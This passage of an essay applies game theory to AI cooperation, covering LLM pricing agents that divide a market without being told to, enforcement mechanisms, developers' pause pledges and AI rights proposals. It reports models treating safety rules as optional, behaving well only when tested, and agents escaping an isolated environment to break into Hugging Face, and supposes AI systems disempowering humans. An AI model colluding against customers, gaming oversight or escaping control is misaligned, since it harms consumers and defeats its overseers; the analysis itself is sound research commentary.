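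Repetition is less certain to help. At δ = 0.8, selection favours players who retaliate permanently over players who always defect only if more than a quarter of the population already retaliates. CoopEval began with enough conditional cooperators, but a real market might not. It also included only six existing models, while a developer in a real market could train a new one to find weaknesses in a mechanism.

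### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

Suppose a game has a Nash equilibrium, such as joint defection, and another outcome that every player prefers. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the players can then achieve the preferred payoffs in equilibrium under mediation or contracts, and also under repetition or the fuller form of reputation if the continuation probability is high enough. The threats that support these equilibria are also credible.

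The theorem does not guarantee that players will reach the better outcome, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. If everyone else ignores the mediator or rejects the contract, no player gains by accepting alone. The mechanisms therefore leave the players with a problem much like an assurance game, and the theory does not determine how often they will solve it.

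Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation did better because they are easier to understand. A contract states its payments openly, and a player facing a mediator only has to decide whether to delegate. One good proposal is also enough for the whole group, and in most of the games at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available, which accounts for much of the gap between mediation and contracts.

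Reputation requires the models to interpret other players' histories, which they did badly. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, which would give players no reason to build a good record. The results were worse with fuller records, even though these should have helped the models tell a cheat from a player that had punished a cheat.

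The models did not seem to calculate the value of future rounds either. Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma hardly changed when the researchers raised δ from 0.7 to 0.9, although in theory this lowers the confidence a player needs to cooperate from 43% to 11%. People in laboratory experiments, by contrast, respond strongly to the chance of meeting again.

A contract can also be unfair even when the average payoff is high. In the public goods game, where everyone gets 1 if all defect and 1.5 if all cooperate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 with contracts and Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. The researchers remark that Claude could be "overly nice". They ran each combination only three times, so the estimates are rough, but the results show that an agent can lose by agreeing to the wrong payments. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies only to these versions of the mechanisms. A reputation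 system with an agreed rule for judging past behaviour might do much better.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

These games affect only their players, but in a market, two sellers who cooperate may do so at their customers' expense. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that we generally want firms to compete on price, and that pricing algorithms that cooperate could be a problem.

Suppose two firms sell the same two products. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, but the product that costs less to make is different for each firm. The price of each product is 100 minus half the quantity of that product on sale. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other, both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If they divide the market, each makes only its lower-cost product, sells 60 units at 70,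 and earns 1,800. Together the firms gain about 711 per round, and their customers lose about 889.

These are the prices and costs from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two language-model agents divided a market in much this way. The agents could not talk to each other, and nobody had told them to collude. They could see each other's past quantities, so each could retaliate if the other entered its market.

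Anything that makes agreements easier to keep can also strengthen a cartel. The two firms could sign a contract requiring a firm that enters the other's market to pay it 500. A court can refuse to enforce such a contract, but an automatic payment system would enforce it unless its designers had prevented this. A mechanism's score on CoopEval therefore does not show whether it would be good for society, and Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion. Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each system, stating what it requires, how well it works and which harms testers have observed.

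### Institutions instead of instructions

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that training alone cannot make groups of AI agents safe. A model may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. In one experiment, a program learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. Models may also treat safety rules as optional when the rules get in the way of a goal, and may behave well only while they believe someone is testing them. Even agents that do what their developers intended can collude, because each is maximising its own firm's profit.

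Pierucci and colleagues propose monitoring agents while they work, and rewarding or punishing them so that following the rules is in their interest, which is similar to what Hobbes concluded about people. They present these measures as an addition to training, not a replacement.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, tested the idea on market division. It paired each of three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with a copy of itself and with each of the others. It compared markets with no rules, markets where the prompt forbade collusion, and markets with an enforcer.

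The enforcer was an ordinary program, not a language model. It checked for signs of market division, such as one firm making nearly all of a product. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and as a last resort suspended the firm from the market. Firms could regain good standing by competing again. Everyone could see the rules in advance.

The researchers apply the usual condition for deterrence, that the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain. In the example above, each firm gains about 356 per round by dividing the market. A 35% fine takes 630 of a firm's 1,800, so it cancels the gain if the enforcer imposes it in at least 56% of rounds.

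| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |

Each column covers 90 runs. The written ban made little difference on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Hobbes would have expected an unenforced rule to have little effect on agents pursuing profit. Enforcement worked much better with every pair of models.

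One weakness in the evidence is that the enforcer punished firms for concentration and specialisation, the same two quantities the researchers used to measure collusion. The firms may have learned to avoid these signs while keeping some of the profit from colluding. The researchers acknowledge that firms could exploit fixed thresholds like the enforcer's. Total profits were 16% lower than in markets with no rules, but fines account for part of that, so the fall does not show how much customers gained. Despite the threat of punishment, the enforcer still imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run, whereas the groups in Ostrom's experiment that chose their own fines hardly needed them.

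### Who enforces the contract

In all these experiments, the researchers' software transferred the points, and the agents could not refuse. Outside the laboratory, someone has to enforce the payments. Suppose Row has cooperated under the contract described earlier, and Column has defected and owes 1.5. Column already has its 3 and would do best to keep all of it. Without an enforcer, the contract relies on Column's promise to pay, which Column has reason to break, just as it had reason to break a promise to cooperate.

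The players could each deposit 1.5 with a third party before they start, but that party could steal the combined 3. If it earns a fee of 0.1 per contract, the deposits are worth thirty fees, so staying honest is more profitable only if it expects more than thirty future contracts. A mediator presents a similar risk, because Column would pay the mediator up to 1 to cooperate on Row's behalf while Column defects. Both are small-scale examples of Hobbes's second danger, a self-interested enforcer.

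An automatic program can hold the deposits so that no person can take them, but it can act only on the information it receives. In a prisoner's dilemma played on a computer, that information includes both moves. When the agreement is with a caterer, somebody has to report whether the food was delivered and whether it was any good, and the parties have to trust the report. Programs that read each other's code have a related problem, because a player needs to know that the code it was shown is the code that will run.

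Published rules make an enforcer easier to check. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' enforcer could apply only the penalties on its published list, and it kept a permanent record of every decision, so an outsider could check whether it had followed its own rules. Weingast sees much the same purpose in a constitution. In both cases, somebody must still be willing and able to act when the enforcer breaks the rules.

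Penalties also work only if there is something to take away. An AI agent may own nothing, in which case a fine falls on the person or firm behind it. If a market bans the agent, its owner may be able to run a copy under a new name, unless someone controls who can register. For now, human institutions can handle much of the enforcement. Owners can sue each other, and companies that run online markets can close accounts. Agents that trade under these conditions are not in a state of nature, because their owners are already subject to a sovereign.

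Repetition is the only mechanism in CoopEval that needs no third party. It reached 0.99 after selection, but it does not help when agents deal only once.

### Simulated sovereigns

Two early studies let agents set up an authority themselves. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), an undergraduate thesis, put four simple programs on a grid of 16 squares. They learned by trial and error which actions earned the most points. On its turn, a program received one point for each square it held. It could gain 10 more by invading another's land, and the victim then lost 25. Ordinary learning programs kept invading one another, and their scores improved only slowly and erratically.

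Long then added a regular vote on whether to defer to a sovereign. If a majority voted in favour, all four programs had to stay on their own land and farm until the next vote, and all received a bonus. If the vote failed, those that had supported the sovereign lost 10 points. Each program also learned from the others' experiences as if they were its own. In three trials of 250,000 moves, the programs came to vote for the sovereign regularly, and invasions fell to zero.

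This tests only a small part of Hobbes's argument. The rules of the game made the vote binding, so the programs never had to keep a covenant that nobody enforced. The sovereign needed no guards or taxes, and the game created its bonus without taking it from anyone. The sovereign was also a fixed rule with no interests, so there was no risk of it abusing its power. Long shows that programs can learn to choose a sovereign when obedience is automatic and well rewarded. Because he tested the changes together, the results do not show how much each contributed.

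*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nine language-model agents, each starting with a little food and some land. Every day an agent could farm, trade or rob another agent. The agents differed in strength, aggressiveness and greed, and each remembered the last 30 actions that involved it. At first they robbed one another freely. Later, some began to submit to others in return for protection, and eventually all the rest submitted to a single agent.

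In this simulation the ruler was one of the agents, with the same kinds of motives as its subjects, and no rule forced the others to obey. This makes the simulation a better model of Hobbes's theory than Long's is. The agents formed their commonwealth by submitting to a stronger agent, which resembles Hobbes's account of sovereignty by conquest more than his covenant among equals.

The simulation is still weak evidence about how a sovereign would arise. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about kings and protection, and probably *Leviathan* itself, so the agents may have been repeating a familiar story. Dai and colleagues also told the agents in their prompt that they wanted peace and stability for long-term survival, which is close to Hobbes's first law of nature. The researchers explain that they chose the ranges for the agents' traits partly so that the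 simulation would still converge on social order.

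## Agreements among AI developers, and between humans and AI systems

The companies that build the most capable AI systems could all slow down to make their models safer. But a company that slows down alone may lose business to rivals that do not, and if AI helps to build better AI, a small lead could soon become a large one. In July 2026, the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described this situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

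Whether that is accurate depends on what one developer's restraint does for everyone else. Suppose four developers can each delay their next model, at a private cost of 3 in lost business. Perhaps every delay makes a disaster a little less likely, which is worth 1 to each of the four. Or perhaps the least careful developer determines the risk, so that delays are worth 4 to each developer if all four delay and nothing otherwise. One developer's payoffs are then:

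| | Every delay helps | Only a joint delay helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay when the other three delay** | 1 | 1 |
| **Go ahead when the other three delay** | 3 | 0 |
| **Delay alone** | −2 | −3 |
| **Go ahead when nobody delays** | 0 | 0 |

If each delay helps on its own, restraint is a public good, but each developer's own payoff is 2 higher if it goes ahead, whatever the others do. If delay helps only when all four developers delay, they are in an assurance game, and each should delay if it is at least 75% sure that the other three will. If the others decide independently, that means being about 91% sure of each one.

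A developer that pledges to delay unconditionally risks being the only one to do so, but it can avoid that risk by pledging to delay only if its rivals do. If only a joint delay helps, this conditional pledge is easy to keep, because nobody gains by going ahead once the others have stopped. If each developer's delay helps on its own, a developer still gains 2 by breaking the pledge, so there must be a penalty for breaking it. In both cases developers have to be able to see what their rivals are doing, and if each waits for evidence about the others, the delay may never begin.

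### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The pledge did not depend on what other companies did.

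Anthropic dropped it in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. On this account, a lone pause could make the world less safe, a worse result than either column of the table shows.

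When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the American federal government had made little progress on AI safety, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

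The new policy still includes pledges to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, though only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. The second condition is hard to meet, because if five competitors each had an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five met it would be only 59%. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, much as each party to Hobbes's covenants judges its own suspicions.

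A company that wanted to leave caution to its rivals would also have dropped the old pledge, and could have given the same reasons, so the wording of the policy can't settle whether Anthropic is free-riding. Its conduct is better evidence. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards without waiting for its rivals, mainly to stop people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. The new policy also lists measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do. This counts against the claim that Anthropic contributes nothing unless others do. However, Anthropic says the cost of the 2025 safeguards was reasonable, so they are weak evidence of what it would do if the cost were much higher.

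Anthropic's old pledge was never as firm as it looked, because the company could rewrite its own policy, and did. A board member quoted by Semafor contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but the old policy had no equivalent of the sailors who refused to untie Odysseus. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. If that view spreads, it will also hurt developers who mean to keep their word.

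### Pauses, promises and an accord

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

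Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the same incident the following month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that AI's growing role in building its successors could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei says the other two require coordination, and that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage.

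Altman promised that OpenAI would bring in such evaluators too, though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he was not endorsing Amodei's whole plan. Conditional pledges need this part of the plan most, because developers who would slow down if others did can act on that only if someone they trust can look inside the other companies. In December, though, Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concluded that evaluators were not getting the full access the companies had promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

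Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent AI developers from coordinating a pause. Courts have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to hold back a product, since cartels do the same. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". That makes it close to what game theorists call cheap talk, or communication that binds no one. It could still help if the developers are in an assurance game, where each prefers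 to cooperate if the others do, because each public signature may make the others a little more confident. If instead each developer's delay helps whatever the others do, a signatory that goes ahead has only its reputation to lose.

### What the autumn's unilateral steps show

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that he announced no agreement with other companies. He suggested *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, as one measure of capability. However, companies test their models on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity its developer measured earlier. A developer could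 therefore formally comply with the limit while its models kept improving.

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards. They wrote that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost", and that a company that slows down does not know whether others are following comparable standards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they did not specify who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them.

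On the same day, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will meanwhile wait 14 days voluntarily, and may lengthen the wait over time. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The 14 days are roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require. A company might behave this way if it were willing to accept some delay alone, and more if its rivals had to do the same.

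The simplest free-rider account does not easily explain these steps. In the left-hand column of the table, a developer that cares only about its own payoff never delays, yet both companies delayed, and OpenAI describes its delay as costly. A more complex free-rider account could still explain the delays, because delaying may bring private benefits that the table leaves out. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the July break-in, so the company had reason to fix the problem whatever its rivals did.

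Amodei describes other private benefits. He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says customers sometimes have a similar effect. Olson would have called these rewards selective incentives, since only the companies that adopt the practice get them. If these incentives are as strong as Amodei suggests, developers will take some safety measures without an agreement. But recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, and they may care more about a visible safeguard than a costly delay.

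### Rules with penalties behind them

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the largest possible fine is €1.2 billion. If the company would gain €300 million by ignoring a rule, that fine deters it when the chance of being caught is at least 25%. If it would gain €2 billion, the fine is too small even if the company is certain to be caught. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, which may be the stronger threat, since a company would lose all its sales of a withdrawn model there.

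The rules that the fines enforce matter as much as the size of the fines. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the EU have begun requiring developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A company can meet this requirement without slowing down. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. Liability for harm is a further penalty, which Amodei wants the law to preserve, but a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

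Amodei would also let public agencies or licensed outside testers block a model's training or release. An enforceable ban works however much a company would gain by going ahead, because it removes that option. But it also gives the enforcer a great deal of power over an industry, which brings back Hobbes's second danger. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually end up controlling their regulators. The largest developers might then turn the rules against smaller competitors.

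### The United States and China

No regulator has authority over states. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue about advanced AI (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Such a channel can stop an accident from looking like an attack, but it does not limit what either country builds.

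The New Indian Express summarises a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of an AI race between two states. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how much each state would lose if AI escaped human control, and how uncertain they are that the prize exists. Depending on these values, both states may pause or both may race. In a third case, both would rather pause but each fears being the only one to do so, as in an assurance game. In a fourth, the leader pauses and the trailing state uses the time to catch up. In the model, this last case ends if the trailing state becomes more worried about a catastrophe, but not if it gets fewer chips.

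That finding complicates Amodei's plan, which combines a slower pace with controls on chip exports to China. He says the controls are meant to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. But China has less to gain from an agreement that would keep it behind for good. If China expected AI to give the United States a decisive advantage, an American promise of fair treatment afterwards would face the same commitment problem as any rising power's promise.

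Compliance with an AI agreement is harder to verify than compliance with nuclear treaties was. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground tests, which the parties could not reliably detect from a distance. The SALT agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count. Amodei offers SALT as a model for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors could tell the difference from inside if both governments admitted them.

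### Trading with AI systems

All these proposals are for agreements among people about AI, whereas Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider agreements with AI systems themselves. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that under present law, humans and AI systems with goals of their own will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side's dominant strategy would be to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would greatly harm both.

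Repeated dealings do not solve this dilemma in the usual way, because a side that has lost all its power cannot retaliate. Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to make peace more valuable. They would give AI systems the legal power to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms, so that the two sides could make many small trades that benefit both. With the payoffs used throughout, and with trade adding 2 for each side while both are at peace, one side's payoffs are:

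| | Other side stays peaceful | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay peaceful without trade** | 2 | 0 |
| **Stay peaceful and trade** | 4 | 0 |
| **Attack** | 3 | 1 |

Without trade, this is the usual prisoner's dilemma. With trade, a side that attacks a peaceful partner gains 3 but gives up 4, so the game becomes an assurance game. Each side should then stay peaceful if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. A side could still start a war out of fear that the other will attack, but it would no longer do so out of greed.

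Each of the three rights protects a different part of the exchange. If an AI system works for a later payment, it has no remedy when the human does not pay unless it can sue for breach of contract. Without property rights, someone could take the payment back. Owning property also gives the AI system something to lose, so a court can fine it. The right to sue for harm lets it seek compensation without using force. Keeping trades small also limits how much either side can lose before it stops dealing with a cheat.

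In a commentary for LawAI, Salib and Goldstein compare these rights to those the law already gives corporations and states, which are also powerful and not human. The comparison is limited because a corporation acts through people whom a court can punish, and no corporation is strong enough to defeat the state that enforces its contracts. If AI systems became stronger than the courts, police and armies that enforce human law, they could keep their own rights by force and ignore everyone else's.

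Salib and Goldstein expect the rights to reduce conflict by giving both sides a stake in trade, as it does in international relations and domestic economies. States have no sovereign above them, yet they often keep the peace with partners they could defeat because they would lose the benefits of trade by fighting. Salib and Goldstein do not claim that the rights would prevent every conflict, and they also consider legal duties for AI systems.

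This answer holds only while AI systems gain enough from trading with people. The economic principle of comparative advantage gives it some support, because even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading. Suppose an AI system can make 100 chips a day or do 50 repairs, and a human workshop can make 1 chip or do 5 repairs. For each repair the AI does itself, it makes 2 fewer chips. If it gives the workshop 5 chips in exchange for 5 repairs, it ends the day with 5 more chips than if it had done those repairs itself, and the workshop gets five times as many chips as it could make. But if the AI could make 10 more chips a day by seizing the workshop's land and electricity, and the workshop could not resist, the AI would gain more by seizing them than by trading.

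If people expected trade with AI systems to stop being worth more than conquest, they would have reason to refuse the rights, or to attack while they still could. The rights might also speed up this change, because AI systems could use their property to buy more computing power. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is therefore most convincing for AI systems that are strong enough to be dangerous but still need human labour, goods or goodwill.

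OpenAI has called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. If developers kept to such limits, human institutions might stay strong enough to enforce contracts with AI systems. But the developers would first have to keep an agreement with one another.
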